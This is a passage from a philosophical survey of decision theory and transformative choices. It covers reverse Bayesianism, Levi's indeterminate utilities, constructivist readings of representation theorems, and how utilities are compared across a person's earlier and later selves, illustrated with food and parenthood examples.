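Economists had been working on similar models for some time. *Awareness of Unawareness* (Karni and Vierø 2014) starts with the acts and consequences a person can describe and adds another consequence, "none of the above". A state specifies what each act would lead to. With two acts and two known consequences, there are nine states, of which she can fully describe four. If she then discovers a third consequence, there are sixteen states, of which she can fully describe nine. The number she can't fully describe has risen from five to seven, although she knows more than before. In this model, a person's sense of her own ignorance can shrink after a discovery, as it did when explorers filled in the map, or grow, as it did after the discovery of the structure of DNA.

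Their model also assigns a utility to the unknown consequence, which is high if the person is excited about the unknown and low if she fears it. In a related model by Evan Piermont, a person's preferences conditional on different events, which he calls "contingency plans", show whether she suspects that she is unaware of something.

Steele and Stefánsson regard a general attitude to the unknown as a last resort for valuing a catch-all, and compare it with Paul's revelatory value. They seem right if the aim is to advise someone, since a man may love surprises and still have good reason to expect that those of a prison sentence would be unpleasant. But Karni and Vierø aim to represent people's choices, and for that purpose it doesn't matter whether the attitude behind a choice was a good reason for it.

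Their work also includes a rule for what happens to beliefs after a discovery. *Reverse Bayesianism* says that the relative probabilities of events a person already knew about should stay the same. In the notation of *Unforeseen Evidence* (2019), if $\pi_0$ and $\pi_1$ are her probabilities before and after the discovery, then for any two familiar events *E* and *F*

$$\frac{\pi_1(E)}{\pi_1(F)} = \frac{\pi_0(E)}{\pi_0(F)}.$$

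Steele and Stefánsson reject reverse Bayesianism as a general requirement. Suppose someone assigns probability 0.4 to sun, 0.4 to cloud and 0.2 to weather she hasn't thought of. She expects that once she thinks of it, her probabilities for sun and cloud will be either 0.6 and 0.2 or 0.2 and 0.6, and she considers these equally likely. Her expected probabilities are still 0.4 each, so she satisfies the version of Awareness Reflection that applies to beliefs. Yet she is certain to violate reverse Bayesianism, because she will become three times as confident of one as of the other.

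For a transformative choice, a more important assumption is that a person's attitudes to risk stay the same as her awareness grows, which *Rationalizable Screening and Disclosure under Unawareness* (2025) describes as one of the key axioms behind reverse Bayesianism. In these models, her ranking of lotteries over familiar outcomes determines her utilities for those outcomes. A woman who would have gambled her savings on a promotion before her child was born, but wouldn't afterwards, doesn't fit the axiom, though she may have learned something about parenthood.

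### When it pays to refine one's values

Steele and Stefánsson ask how to value an option whose details are missing, while London and Mohseni (2025), in *Learning the Value of Value Learning*, ask whether it is worth working out more of the details before choosing. In their opening example, an arborist and a baker want the same rare orange. At first, each sees only a choice between dividing it and fighting over it. On reflection, they realise that the arborist mainly wants the seeds and the baker mainly wants the rind, so dividing it that way suits both better than the rough compromise they had in mind.

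The model treats an option as a bundle that a person can unpack. Suppose that *A* is the best option, or one of the best, on her present list, and that its utility is $U_0(A)$. By thinking harder she can distinguish two ways of doing *A*. She doesn't yet know the utilities she will assign to them, $u_1$ and $u_2$, or the probability *q* that if she did *A* she would do it in the first way. London and Mohseni make two main assumptions. One is that her present utility equals the average she expects to arrive at:

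$$U_0(A) = \mathbb{E}[q u_1 + (1-q) u_2].$$

This is a close relative of Awareness Reflection, and it rules out someone who already expects *A* to look worse on closer inspection. The other assumption is that she gives some positive probability to $u_1$ and $u_2$ being different. If *q* is also strictly between 0 and 1, then

$$\mathbb{E}[\max(u_1, u_2)] > U_0(A).$$

The larger of two numbers is never below their weighted average, and it is above the average whenever the numbers differ. Because she thinks the two versions of *A* may differ in value, she expects the better one to be worth more than *A* is to her now. Refining *A* therefore has strictly positive expected value if it requires no sacrifice.

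For example, suppose a visitor to Australia values Vegemite toast at 1, more than any other breakfast on offer. She thinks there is an even chance that, if she considered how to prepare it, she would value a thin scraping with butter at 4 and a thick layer at −2. Otherwise she would value both at 1. If she would be equally likely to spread it either way, the average in each case is 1, as the first assumption requires. But if she thinks first, she can choose the better version, so her expected value is 0.5 × 4 + 0.5 × 1 = 2.5. Thinking is therefore worth 1.5 to her before she subtracts its cost. London and Mohseni show that when each round of refinement has a fixed cost and brings less than the one before, she should continue as long as the expected gain from the next round is at least its cost.

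The gain comes entirely from being able to choose between the two versions. The visitor can decide how thickly to spread the Vegemite, but she can't decide whether it will taste wonderful or revolting. If she distinguishes those two possibilities in thought, she has a more detailed description of the same gamble, and its expected value is still 1. A prospective parent can likewise distinguish having a child now from having one in five years, or raising it alone from raising it with a sister next door. She may well prefer one of these versions, but she can't choose the version in which she turns out to love being a parent.

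The theorem also assumes that she can do the refining before she acts, but in Paul's cases the details that matter most become available only after the choice. London and Mohseni themselves distinguish the changes they model from those that transformative experiences cause, since in their model a person only becomes more precise about what she already cares about.

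## The view that the utility is indeterminate

Fine-graining and the awareness model both result in a single utility for Vegemite toast. Suppose the toast might be worth anything from −12 to 10 to the chooser, and her usual breakfast is worth 0. If, for simplicity, she considers only the two extremes, she ought to eat the toast if she is more than about 55 per cent confident that it is worth 10.

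In 2015 John Collins objected that decision theory should leave room for *rational neophobia*, a reluctance to try something whose value one can't know. On the natural reading, someone with this reluctance needn't expect the toast to be bad. Collins suggested that a theory by the philosopher Isaac Levi might accommodate this reluctance, because it allows utilities to be indeterminate, which means that no single number is the right one. Levi had applied the idea mainly to conflicts of value and puzzles about risk, and Collins proposed extending it to experiences whose value a person can't know in advance.

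### Levi's two tests

Levi replaces the chooser's single utility function with a set of functions that are all *permissible* for her to use. In *Obligation and Permission When There Is a Second Best*, Levi (2006) considers it extremely unrealistic to suppose that people assign exact utilities, but realistic to suppose that they are committed to a set of them. He also holds that if two utility functions are permissible, so is every weighted average of them. A chooser who may value the toast at −12 or at 10 may therefore value it at anything in between.

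Her options then face a test that Levi calls *E-admissibility*. An option *A* passes if the set contains at least one function *u* such that

$$EU_u(A) \geq EU_u(B) \quad \text{for every available option } B.$$

She has to choose an option that passes, but expected utility doesn't determine which. Both the toast and her usual breakfast pass, because the toast is best if she values it at 10 and her usual breakfast is best if she values the toast at −12.

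An agent can then use some other consideration to choose between the admissible options. She might go by the worst case and choose the option whose lowest permissible value is highest. The lowest value is −12 for the toast and 0 for the usual breakfast, so she would eat the usual breakfast. Someone more adventurous could go by the best case and eat the toast, and she would be just as rational. Comparing −12 with 0 requires all the permissible functions to share a scale, which they can do by assigning the same values to familiar outcomes such as losing a pound.

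Levi's theory compares worst cases only among admissible options, so unlike maximin it doesn't reject the marmalade bet. That bet is definitely worth 1.5, so declining it isn't admissible. Because Vegemite is unfamiliar, the Vegemite bet is worth between −6.5 and 4.5. Betting and declining are therefore both admissible, and the theory selects declining because it has the better worst case.

### What separates neophobia from other kinds of caution

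The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) divides expected-utility theory into a utility function, a probability function and a rule for combining them. A cautious person can depart from the theory at any of these points. For example, suppose a café offers our chooser a covered plate instead of her usual breakfast.

Suppose a diner is offered a plate, and a fair coin has determined whether it holds a dish she values at 10 or one she values at −8. She knows both dishes well, and the plate is worth 1 on average. If she turns it down, she is averse to risk. Now suppose the plate holds one of the same two dishes, but she has no idea how the kitchen chose. Her utilities are still definite, but her credence in getting the good dish may be imprecise, which could make her hesitate. Finally, suppose she knows the plate holds Vegemite toast, which she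 has never tasted. She knows which dish she will get but is unsure what it is worth to her. The kind of neophobe Collins has in mind can accept the plate chosen by coin flip and refuse the toast.

Someone who dislikes novelty would refuse it too, but for a different reason. Suppose that the newness of a food lowers its utility for her by 3, and she learns from an infallible source that she would value the taste at 2. She still refuses, because the toast's overall utility for her is −1. Given the same information, the neophobe subtracts nothing for newness, so she now has a single utility of 2 for the toast and eats it. Psychologists use "neophobia" more broadly. Lafraire (2026) applies the term to any reluctance to try unfamiliar foods, and says it probably involves both uncertainty and avoidance of perceived risk.

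Dougherty and colleagues explain reluctance to try durian by attitudes to risk rather than by indeterminate utilities. They consider Mary, who has never tasted durian, in a case where people who have tasted it are evenly split about it. They think she ought to decline if she is risk-averse and may eat it if she is risk-loving. This explains some refusals of new foods, but not a refusal by someone who happily takes the same risk with foods she knows.

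*Uncertainty in the Context of Pragmatist Philosophy and Rational Choice Theory* (Helzner 2011) presents Levi's approach as unusual among theories designed for choices with unknown probabilities. Most of the others keep the standard theory's complete ranking of options and weaken its independence condition, whereas Levi gives up the complete ranking.

### Whether it is only ignorance

One objection is that the toast's utility is determinate. The chooser would either like the toast or dislike it, and since she doesn't yet know which, she should average over the possibilities.

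Levi's reply depends on the difference between a function's being permissible and its being possibly true. He develops it for probabilities in a dispute with Peter Gärdenfors and Nils-Eric Sahlin, who let a person treat several probability functions as if one of them were true. Levi (1982), in *Ignorance, Probability and Rational Choice*, imagines that Miss Julie can't decide whether her probability that a certain tennis player will win should be 0.9 or 0.1. If one of these numbers were true, she could have a credence about which it was. Suppose she thinks them equally likely. Then her probability that the player will win is

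0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.5.

She now has to use 0.5, so she has rejected both numbers she was supposed to be undecided between. Levi concludes that such judgments are neither true nor false, and he holds the same view of value judgments. If he is right, a chooser who averages 10 and −12 to get −1 has replaced her indecision with a definite opinion.

But Levi accepts that there are facts about a person's attitudes and about chances, such as how strongly a coin is biased. A person can be uncertain about these facts without contradiction. Whether our chooser will enjoy the toast looks like a fact of this kind. Expecting it to be worth −1 on average is compatible with not knowing whether it will be worth 10 or −12, just as a credence of 0.5 in heads is compatible with not knowing which way the coin is biased. So the objection seems right for a new food.

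Levi's view is more convincing when a person can predict her life well but still hasn't decided what matters most to her. Suppose a woman learns exactly how devoted she would be to a child and how little time she would have left for music. She may still have no settled view about how much music she would give up for that devotion, and there may be no further fact for her to discover. Her utility for parenthood would then be indeterminate, but not because she lacks information.

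Collins's proposal, however, concerns unknowable value, not conflicts between known values. A defender might say that the chooser can't average because she has no evidence for any credences about the toast. But this makes her case resemble the one in which the kitchen chose the plate in some unknown way. Her credences would be imprecise, but her utilities could still be definite.

### How the set determines the verdict

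The worst-case test depends only on the lowest permissible value. If the toast could be worth anything from −0.1 to 1,000, the neophobe still keeps her usual breakfast, but she has to eat the toast if she stops treating the negative values as permissible. Her choice can depend entirely on whether she keeps one unlikely value in the set.

Good evidence should presumably rule out some values. Mary, for example, has little reason to keep a utility function that makes the Mystery Closet a bad experience, since every customer valued it. But Levi says a person runs no risk of error when she discards a permissible probability function, since such functions are neither true nor false. If the same is true of utilities, it is unclear what makes discarding one right or wrong. Levi also favours ruling out as few functions as possible, to keep an open mind. Under the worst-case test, an open-minded person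 would then refuse more new foods than a dogmatic one. Averaging without evidence also depends on how the chooser lists the possibilities, but a very unlikely value can decide the worst case while having little effect on an average.

The relations between utilities within the set matter too. Suppose the café serves marmalade toast, Vegemite toast and durian, and the last two are new to our chooser. One of her permissible functions favours Vegemite, another favours durian, and the rest are averages of these two:

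| | Favours Vegemite | Favours durian | Halfway between |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vegemite toast | 10 | 0 | 5 |
| Durian | 0 | 10 | 5 |
| Marmalade toast | 4 | 4 | 4 |

Marmalade toast isn't best on any of these utility functions, since one of the new foods is always worth at least 5. It is therefore inadmissible, so she has to eat something new, even though marmalade has by far the best worst case. If the café runs out of durian, marmalade becomes admissible again, and she should choose it because its worst case is better. Levi makes the same point about two leaders who disagree about a war. A compromise that both consider closer to the worst option than to the best is prohibited when all three options are available, but permitted when either extreme is missing.

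Levi accepts that what is permissible depends heavily on what else is available. This is awkward for Collins, because a second unfamiliar food can force the neophobe to give up the familiar one, marmalade. She can keep marmalade if she also has a permissible function on which both new foods are worth 0, since marmalade would then be best on that function. She could also adopt a weaker test, favoured by Amartya Sen and Peter Walley, that rules out an option only if some single alternative is better on every permissible function. Marmalade passes this test, but Levi rejects the test as too lax, so someone who relies on it needs a different theory from his.

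### Being led into a loss

A person with gaps in her preferences can also make a series of permissible choices that leaves her worse off by her own standards. Suppose she has a breakfast worth 1, and the waiter offers to exchange it for Vegemite toast. Accepting is permissible because the toast may be worth more than 1. He then offers to exchange the toast for a breakfast worth 0. Accepting is again permissible, because the toast may be worth less than 0. If she accepts both offers, she goes from 1 to 0, which is a loss on every permissible utility function.

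One reply is that she should evaluate whole plans. Accepting both offers is worth 0 and refusing both is worth 1, so accepting both is the worse plan on every permissible function. She also avoids that plan if she uses the worst-case test, since she would then refuse the waiter's first offer and keep the breakfast worth 1.

But that test can also lead to a loss when the menu changes. In the café with three dishes, she can't choose marmalade, so suppose she takes Vegemite. The waiter then offers to replace it with marmalade toast for a small charge. After the charge, the marmalade would be worth 3.5 to her. With only these two options, both are admissible and marmalade has the better worst case. She accepts, and so pays a charge for marmalade toast that she could have had without it.

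If she expects the offer, and expects to accept it, she can see that taking Vegemite leads to a utility of 3.5. Marmalade, at 4, is then the best option from the start, provided she would get the same offer after choosing durian. An unexpected offer is harder to deal with. She could adopt a policy of never accepting anything that is worse, on every permissible function, than an option she has already turned down. This prevents the loss, but it makes her choice depend on her past. Another customer with the same utilities and the same plate, who never had the chance to order marmalade, could accept the waiter's offer. This dependence seems tolerable, since carrying out a plan often requires people to remember what they have already given up. The danger is greater for someone who moves repeatedly between careers than for someone deciding whether to have a child, since she can't exchange a child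 for anything else.

### Choices that existing values do not settle

Levi's theory lets a person take any option that passes its tests, but taking it doesn't give her a further reason in its favour. Chang (2015), in *Transformative Choices*, argues that choosing an option can give her such a reason. She first distinguishes two ways a choice can change someone. Sometimes the change comes from what happens afterwards. Mike May, blind for 43 years, had an operation that partly restored his sight, and then struggled to hold a conversation while looking at the other person. In other cases the choice itself changes the person. A Hollywood plastic surgeon who decides to become a volunteer doctor in a war zone may be a different person as soon as she has made up her mind.

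Chang thinks that cases like May's, including Paul's, pose no special problem for ordinary theories of rational choice. She doubts that many experiences are as impossible to know in advance as Paul claims. The surgeon's case is different, because those theories assume that choosing something can't itself create a reason to choose it. According to Chang, a person can create such a reason by committing herself to an option.

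This invites the objection that people could justify anything by choosing it. Chang cites the philosopher G. A. Cohen's case of a member of the Mafia who gives himself a reason to shoot an enemy in the kneecaps simply by willing it. She replies that the power to create reasons has limits. The main one, in her wider work, is that commitments create reasons only where the reasons a person already has don't settle the matter. In the Mafia case, the victim's suffering surely does settle it. But if a woman has good reasons both to have a child and to remain childless, those reasons may not settle which she should do. If she commits herself to being a parent, she gains a reason to go through with it, which could also stop her from switching back and forth between options and ending up worse off. However, she can't use Chang's view to decide which commitment to make or to find out which life would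 be better for her.

Edna Ullmann-Margalit (2006) also thought that a person's existing values can't settle big decisions. She argued that such decisions tend to change the person who makes them, so it is unclear whether that person should go by her preferences from before or after the change. Ullmann-Margalit used the word *picking* for selecting without a preference, as a shopper does when she takes one of several identical tins of soup. Someone making a big decision may also have no preference that could settle it, but picking seems reckless when the lives she is choosing between aren't interchangeable.

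Ullmann-Margalit allowed that a person could still act reasonably, even if not by the standard of maximising utility, by taking small, reversible steps. A couple can live together before they marry, and someone tempted by the countryside can rent a house there before selling her flat. But small steps can also lead a person into a life she never decided on. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on transformative experience describes love as happening this way. Neither coffee with a new acquaintance nor the dinner that follows transforms anyone, but decades later a person may have formed a bond she couldn't have imagined at the start. A couple who want living together to be a real trial therefore need to decide early what would make them end it.

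## The view that preferences come before utilities

Most of the replies so far are attempts to find a value for Vegemite toast so that the chooser can form a preference about it. A constructivist starts with the preferences instead. If the chooser already prefers the toast to some things and prefers other things to the toast, her utility for it is a number that summarises those preferences, so she has a utility as soon as she has the preferences. Randell lists Khan, Collins and Pettigrew among the philosophers who deny that Paul's problem is insurmountable, and notes that the problem doesn't arise on a constructivist reading of the theory.

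The chooser said earlier that Vegemite toast would be as good as a 40 per cent chance of the restaurant dinner and a 60 per cent chance of losing a pound. It was unclear whether she had reported her utility or guessed at it. A constructivist sees no difference between the two. If she really would treat the toast and the lottery as equally good whenever she had to choose, the toast is worth 3 to her, and she should take the Vegemite bet, which is worth 1.

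### What a representation theorem proves

Constructivists rely on *representation theorems*. Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that a person's preferences among lotteries meet their four conditions (completeness, transitivity, continuity and independence) exactly when there is a utility function *u* such that, for any two lotteries *A* and *B*,

$$A \succsim B \quad \text{if and only if} \quad EU_u(A) \geq EU_u(B),$$

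where $A \succsim B$ means that she likes *A* at least as much as *B*. Any other function that fits her preferences has the form $au + b$, with *a* above zero, so only the zero and the unit are left open.

Their theorem takes the chances as given. In 1954 the statistician Leonard Savage derived both a person's credences and her utilities from her preferences among acts with uncertain results. In *Decision Theory without Representation Theorems*, Easwaran calls it the orthodox view that preferences among such acts are the fundamental concept of decision theory, and he finds this view in Savage and Jeffrey. He develops an alternative but doesn't claim to have a sufficient argument for rejecting the orthodox view.

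A theorem of this kind shows that some utility function fits a person's preferences, but not that the function measures how strongly she feels. Suppose a woman's desires for three outcomes have strengths of 0, 36 and 100, and she ranks gambles by the average square root of these strengths. She prefers the middle outcome for certain, which scores 6, to an even chance of the other two, which scores 5, although the gamble has the higher average strength of desire (50 against 36). Her preferences meet all four conditions, since they maximise the expectation of a function with the values 0, 6 and 10. A realist who thinks she ought to maximise the average strength of her desires can't use the theorem to show that she is mistaken.

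The realist could argue instead that maximising expected utility gives the best results over many repetitions, but a person can have a first child only once. Since Paul's challenge assumes a realist reading, it needs some other reason why a person should maximise the expectation of her felt utilities. This doesn't refute Paul, who is asking how people deliberate and can treat the principle as a plausible starting point, but it does mean that the theorems support the constructivist more directly than they support the view she challenges.

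### Conditions that an untried experience strains

The theorems apply only to someone who meets the conditions, and completeness is the condition most in doubt when an option involves an untried experience. Pettigrew points out that Paul's challenge would work against the constructivist if the applicant had no defined preference between applying to adopt and not applying until she chose. He adds that Paul's argument doesn't establish this, because it concerns what the applicant knows. In her answer to Collins, Paul went further and said that someone who can't grasp an outcome lacks a real preference about it.

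Neither position seems right for every case. Many people who have never tasted durian would refuse to eat it, and it would be odd to deny that they have a preference. But the preference may not be precise enough to yield a number. One can test for precision by slightly improving one of the options. Suppose the chooser can't decide between Vegemite toast and the 40 per cent lottery. If she is indifferent, raising the chance of the dinner to 45 per cent must make her prefer the lottery. If she still can't decide at 45 per cent, or anywhere from 30 to 60, she has a gap in her preferences.

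With a gap of that size, the toast's utility is between 2 and 5, so the Vegemite bet is worth between 0.5 and 2 and she should still accept it. If the gap extended down to 10 per cent, the toast might be worth 0 and the bet −0.5. She would then need a rule for choosing with incomplete preferences, such as Levi's.

Some economists close such gaps by identifying preference with choice. The applicant will either apply or not, so on this view she must prefer one to the other. But a single choice reveals only which option she picked. To assign a utility to parenthood, someone would have to offer her a series of choices between adopting a child and various lotteries, and nobody does. Her choice would also look the same whether she preferred adopting or had no preference and had to do one or the other.

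Continuity is less of a problem, because a woman who says she wouldn't accept any chance of coming to resent her own child would presumably accept one in a million for the sake of a happy family. Independence is harder to defend, because Collins's neophobe and Randell's mountaineer both care about uncertainty for its own sake. All the conditions concern a person's preferences at one time, so someone who prefers her friends before she has a child and her family afterwards violates none of them. The theorems alone therefore don't solve the problem of personally transformative experiences.

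### Coherence without good grounds

Suppose two sisters have never tasted Vegemite, and both have coherent preferences. One values Vegemite toast at 3 because she likes the yellow label, and the other values it at −3 because she once had a nightmare about yeast. Constructivism gives no grounds for criticizing either sister.

Pettigrew calls this the "preference-first conception" of decision theory and describes a drawback. Someone asked to justify her choice can say that she preferred it. If then asked to justify the preference, she can't cite her credences and utilities, because she has them only in virtue of having that preference. Pettigrew observes that in practice people do answer the second question, by saying how likely the outcomes are and how much they value them.

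Randell, who credits Paul with the point, suggests that uninformed preferences may be just as bad as uninformed utilities. That seems correct. The constructivist can show that the chooser has a utility for Vegemite toast, and therefore that the theory can represent her, but cannot show that her preference is reliable.

Coherence does help a person who has firm views about simple choices and wants to settle a complicated one. It can also reveal a conflict. If the chooser values the toast at 3 and refuses the Vegemite bet, something has to change, since the bet is worth 1 to her. She could accept it, lower her value for the toast, or decide that losing a pound bothers her more than she had thought. The theory gives no reason to prefer any one of these. With familiar foods she could return to the preference she was surest of, but all her preferences about Vegemite are equally uninformed.

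Randell's doctoral thesis, *Making transformative decisions* (2024), argues that for a realist the underlying problem is knowing one's own desires. Other people's evidence can help a person recognise what is desirable, but it can't settle what she desires. A constructivist might reply that she can find out what she wants by making up her mind. This is true, but someone with a gap in her preferences still needs some basis for doing so.

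### Choosing a menu before knowing one's taste

Economists have found a way to detect people's uncertainty about their own tastes from their preferences alone. Suppose a hotel guest must decide tonight whether the kitchen should keep marmalade toast, Vegemite toast, or both available for her breakfast. In the morning she will taste a spoonful of Vegemite before she orders. If she already knew which she would like better, having both available would be no better than having that one. So if she prefers having both to having either one alone, she is acting like someone who doesn't yet know her taste. Keeping both available is valuable for the same reason that a reversible trial was worth 2.8 in the adoption example.

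David Kreps gave this idea a representation theorem in 1979. Besides completeness and transitivity, he required that a larger menu never be worse than a smaller one it contains. He also required that if adding some dishes to a menu makes no difference, adding them to a larger version of that menu makes no difference either. A person whose preferences among menus meet these conditions behaves as if she had a list of possible tastes and valued a menu *M* by the best dish on it for each taste *s*:

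$$V(M) = \sum_{s} \max_{d \in M} u(d, s).$$

Kreps's conditions allow quite different lists of tastes to fit the same preferences. In 2001 Eddie Dekel, Barton Lipman and Aldo Rustichini replaced the dishes with lotteries over dishes and, with stronger conditions, proved that the list of tastes is unique. When there are finitely many tastes and larger menus are never worse, their formula can be written as

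$$V(M) = \sum_{s} p_s \max_{d \in M} u(d, s),$$

where $p_s$ is the probability of taste *s*. This looks like fine-graining with the credences and utilities read off from choices. The trouble is that choices determine only the product of the two. Here are two versions of the hotel guest:

| | Probability | Vegemite | Marmalade |
|---|---|---|---|
| First version, likes Vegemite | 0.5 | 6 | 2 |
| First version, dislikes Vegemite | 0.5 | −3 | 2 |
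| Second version, likes Vegemite | 0.25 | 12 | 4 |
| Second version, dislikes Vegemite | 0.75 | −2 | 4/3 |

The second version halves the probability that she likes Vegemite and doubles her utilities if she does. The probability that she doesn't like it rises from 0.5 to 0.75, so her utilities in that case shrink by a third. In both versions, Vegemite alone is worth 1.5, marmalade alone is worth 2, and having both is worth 4. Every other menu also has the same value in both versions, so no choice among menus could show which version describes her.

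The difference matters when she wants to use outside evidence. Suppose a survey persuades her that her chance of liking Vegemite is 0.3, and she must order without a tasting. In the first version, Vegemite is worth 0.3 × 6 + 0.7 × (−3) = −0.3 and marmalade 2, so she should order marmalade. In the second, Vegemite is worth 2.2 and marmalade about 2.13, so she should order Vegemite. An observer could tell from her order which version is correct, but only if the observer already knew that she had adopted a credence of 0.3.

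An extra assumption would rule out the second version. Suppose marmalade toast is worth exactly 3 more to her than losing a pound, whether or not she turns out to like Vegemite. Fixing the size of that gap fixes the unit for each taste, and then only one set of probabilities fits her choices. Fixing the value of marmalade alone wouldn't be enough, since the unit could still vary. The assumption is reasonable for a spread but much less so for parenthood, which may change how much money, sleep and free evenings matter to a person.

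In the model, someone learns her taste after she picks a menu but before she picks from it. Parenthood also lacks this stage, because a prospective parent learns her taste only after she has had the child.

### When the risk is part of what a person values

Von Neumann and Morgenstern's method compares a lottery with an outcome the person would get for certain. Randell objects to its assumption of *chance instrumentalism*, the view that a chance of something good matters only as a way of getting it. People enjoy winning a raffle partly because they were unlikely to win, even when the prize is worth less than the ticket. Stefánsson and Richard Bradley proved that if a rational person accepts chance instrumentalism and matches her credences to the chances she knows of, the value of a chance must be proportional to its size. Since Randell wants to keep the rule about credences, she gives up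 chance instrumentalism.

Randell's mountaineer values the danger as part of the climb, and Randell thinks something similar is true of teaching. A new teacher risks coming to understand why her colleagues are jaded, and ceasing to care about her pupils herself. If she keeps caring, she can take a pride in it that a job without those risks couldn't give her. Randell doesn't claim that anyone wants the bad result, such as a climber's broken leg.

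Under this method, the climber works out what reaching the summit of Everest is worth by supposing that she is certain to reach it. If this means that the climb involves no danger, she is valuing something closer to a ride in a cable car. She could try to value "reaching the summit after a dangerous climb", but Randell objects that dangers she is guaranteed to overcome aren't dangers.

This last step seems mistaken. A climber back at camp is certain that she survived, but the climb was still dangerous. A simpler reply is to treat the attempt as the prize, rather than the summit. Someone certain of a place on tomorrow's expedition still faces all its dangers. If she is indifferent between that place and a gamble with a 75 per cent chance of an outcome worth 10 and a 25 per cent chance of one worth 0, the attempt, including its danger, is worth 7.5 to her.

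Pettigrew suggested a similar reply to Randell, in which utilities attach to acts together with their outcomes. Randell answers that building risk into the description of an outcome respects the letter of chance instrumentalism but not its spirit. If any risk can become part of an outcome, someone who violates independence can always redescribe her options until she no longer does, and independence then rules nothing out.

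The reply also supports fine-graining less than it might seem to. It produces one number for becoming a teacher, which covers everything that might follow. Fine-graining calculates that number from separate states, each of which specifies how the job turns out. If a person values the risk itself, the values of these states may not add up to what the whole is worth to her. The same problem can arise for people who don't enjoy danger. A parent's fear that her child might come to harm makes parenthood worse, but that fear is missing from a state in which the child is certain to be safe.

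Another defence of fine-graining says the chooser can rely on numbers that other people report. These numbers already include those people's attitudes to the risks, so she needn't measure anything herself. Randell replies that those people can't then have found their numbers by von Neumann and Morgenstern's method, and that the obvious alternative, Buchak's risk-weighted theory, also keeps attitudes to risk separate from utilities. Randell adds that a chooser who relies on reports may overlook dangers she ought to prepare for. That is a good reason to think about the dangers, but it doesn't show that the reported numbers are wrong.

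For a realist, Randell's argument implies that the method mismeasures utilities that really exist. The problem for a constructivist is that if a person's preferences break the independence condition, no utility function of the usual kind fits them, so there are no utilities for the method to mismeasure.

### Whose scale a reported number is on

A utility that someone has measured correctly is still on her own scale. In the adoption example, adopting was worth −0.8 to the applicant because 30 per cent of parents were unhappy enough to value parenthood at −12. Suppose now that the unhappy parents happened to use a unit half the size of hers. Their −12 is −6 on her scale, and adopting is worth

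0.1 × 10 + 0.6 × 3 + 0.3 × (−6) = 1,

so she should apply. Halving all of an unhappy parent's utilities leaves every one of that parent's preferences as it was, so nothing in those preferences could tell the applicant which sum to use. The hotel guest's two versions differed in just this way.

One proposal, the *zero-one rule*, gives everyone's worst outcome a utility of 0 and everyone's best outcome a utility of 1. Pettigrew rejects it because people could change their utilities by imagining new outcomes. A woman might value losing a pound, her worst outcome, at −1 and the restaurant dinner, her best, at 9. Marmalade toast, which she values at 4, is halfway between them and gets a utility of 0.5. If she then thinks of a torture that she would value at −91, the toast's utility rises to 0.95, although she likes it no more than before.

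The economist John Harsanyi pioneered another approach, in which one person compares lives as well as outcomes. The applicant would ask whether she would prefer to be herself without a child or a particular parent, with that parent's tastes. If Paul is right, she can't make this comparison.

Pettigrew proposes his own way of comparing a person's earlier and later selves. In his example, Aneri is choosing between becoming a police officer and becoming a conservation officer, and she would come to value conformity more if she joined the police. She might say afterwards that ice cream matters to her as much as ever, in the sense that she still prefers chocolate to vanilla by the same amount. Chocolate and vanilla can't serve as two fixed points on a common scale, because once she has joined, eating chocolate ice cream means eating it as a police officer, which she values more than she used to.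 The constant difference between the flavors gives the two scales the same unit but does not fix the zero. The zero matters because her choice of career determines which later self she will have, and adding 5 to all the police officer's utilities could reverse the comparison with the conservation officer's.

Pettigrew therefore looks for a change in how much she values one outcome that equals a gap she used to see between two outcomes. He calls this the *matching intervals* solution. Let $U_0$ be her earlier utilities and $U_1$ her later ones, and suppose she can judge that

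$$U_0(o_1) - U_0(o_2) = U_0(o_2) - U_1(o_2).$$

Suppose $o_2$ is being a police officer who eats chocolate ice cream, and $o_1$ is being one who eats vanilla. She used to value $o_2$ at 6 and $o_1$ at 4. The equation gives $U_1(o_2) = 8$, so her value for $o_2$ has risen by 2, the difference between her old values for the two outcomes.

She needs a second judgment of the same form. Suppose she used to value conservation work at 9, or at 12 with a better salary, and she judges that its value to her has since fallen by as much as the better salary would have added then, so it is now 6. These two judgments fix the whole scale. If her later preferences, taken alone, put conservation work at 0 and police work with chocolate at 1, any later utility *u* becomes 2*u* + 6 on her earlier scale.

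Pettigrew thinks this is reasonable to ask of people, since they only have to compare differences, not introspect how intense a desire is in absolute terms. The method can also be checked, because an outcome at 0.5 on her later preferences should come out at 7. If she put it at 4 in a third judgment, she would know that at least one of the three was wrong.

However, it works best for someone looking back. As a police officer, Aneri could remember what she used to value, but she has to choose before she has changed. She could ask an officer who has been through the change. That officer can compare their own earlier and later selves, but Aneri would still have to compare the officer's earlier self with her own, which is a comparison between two people. Even if they had the same preferences before joining, their units of utility might have differed.

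A strict constructivist can't use the proposal, because a person's preferences between options don't reveal how much an outcome has gone up in value since last year. A judgment about that increase has to be about real mental states. A realist can accept such judgments, but must then explain to Paul how a person makes them about a self she has yet to become.

Yoaav Isaacs would avoid the comparison between selves. As Randell reports his view, a person needn't compromise between her present and future utilities, because she can give her future ones due consideration within her present ones. A prospective parent might prefer to have a child now partly because she would be glad of it later. Her decision would then use only her present scale. But coherence doesn't determine how much consideration is due, since she could satisfy every condition of the theorem whether she gave her future gladness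 great weight or none.

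## Whose verdict on the experience counts

A prospective parent may want to give weight to how glad she would be later, because by then she would have lived both with and without a child. John Stuart Mill turned this idea into a test in *Utilitarianism* (1861). He said the better of two pleasures is the one that people who have had both prefer, setting aside any feeling that they ought to prefer it. Ideally all or almost all of these judges agree, and if they don't, the majority decides. By this test, our chooser should ask people who have eaten both marmalade and Vegemite. Gibbs (1986), in *Higher and Lower Pleasures*, notes that Mill relied on such judges to measure the quantity of a pleasure as well as its quality.

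A judge comparing two experiences has to rely on memory, since she can't have both at once. Strohmaier and Messerli (2023), in *Preference Change*, distinguish remembering what an experience was like from remembering how one valued it. Mothers remember that childbirth hurt, but often can't recall how the pain felt. If people could recall a rollercoaster ride perfectly, they would never need to ride again. A judge whose memory of the feeling has faded isn't really comparing two experiences, because she can only report what she thought of the feeling at the time.

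She must also still be able to enjoy both. Mill admitted that some people who have known higher pleasures settle for lower ones, but he thought they had usually lost the capacity for the higher ones through lack of time or opportunity. That surely happens, but if we take the choice of a lower pleasure as proof of a lost capacity, no judge could ever testify against Mill's ranking. We need separate evidence of the loss. For example, if a man who has given up poetry for television can no longer tell a good line from a bad one, we have grounds for discounting his preference, whichever of the two he prefers. Even a good judge may have different tastes from the person who consults her.

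### A fully informed version of oneself

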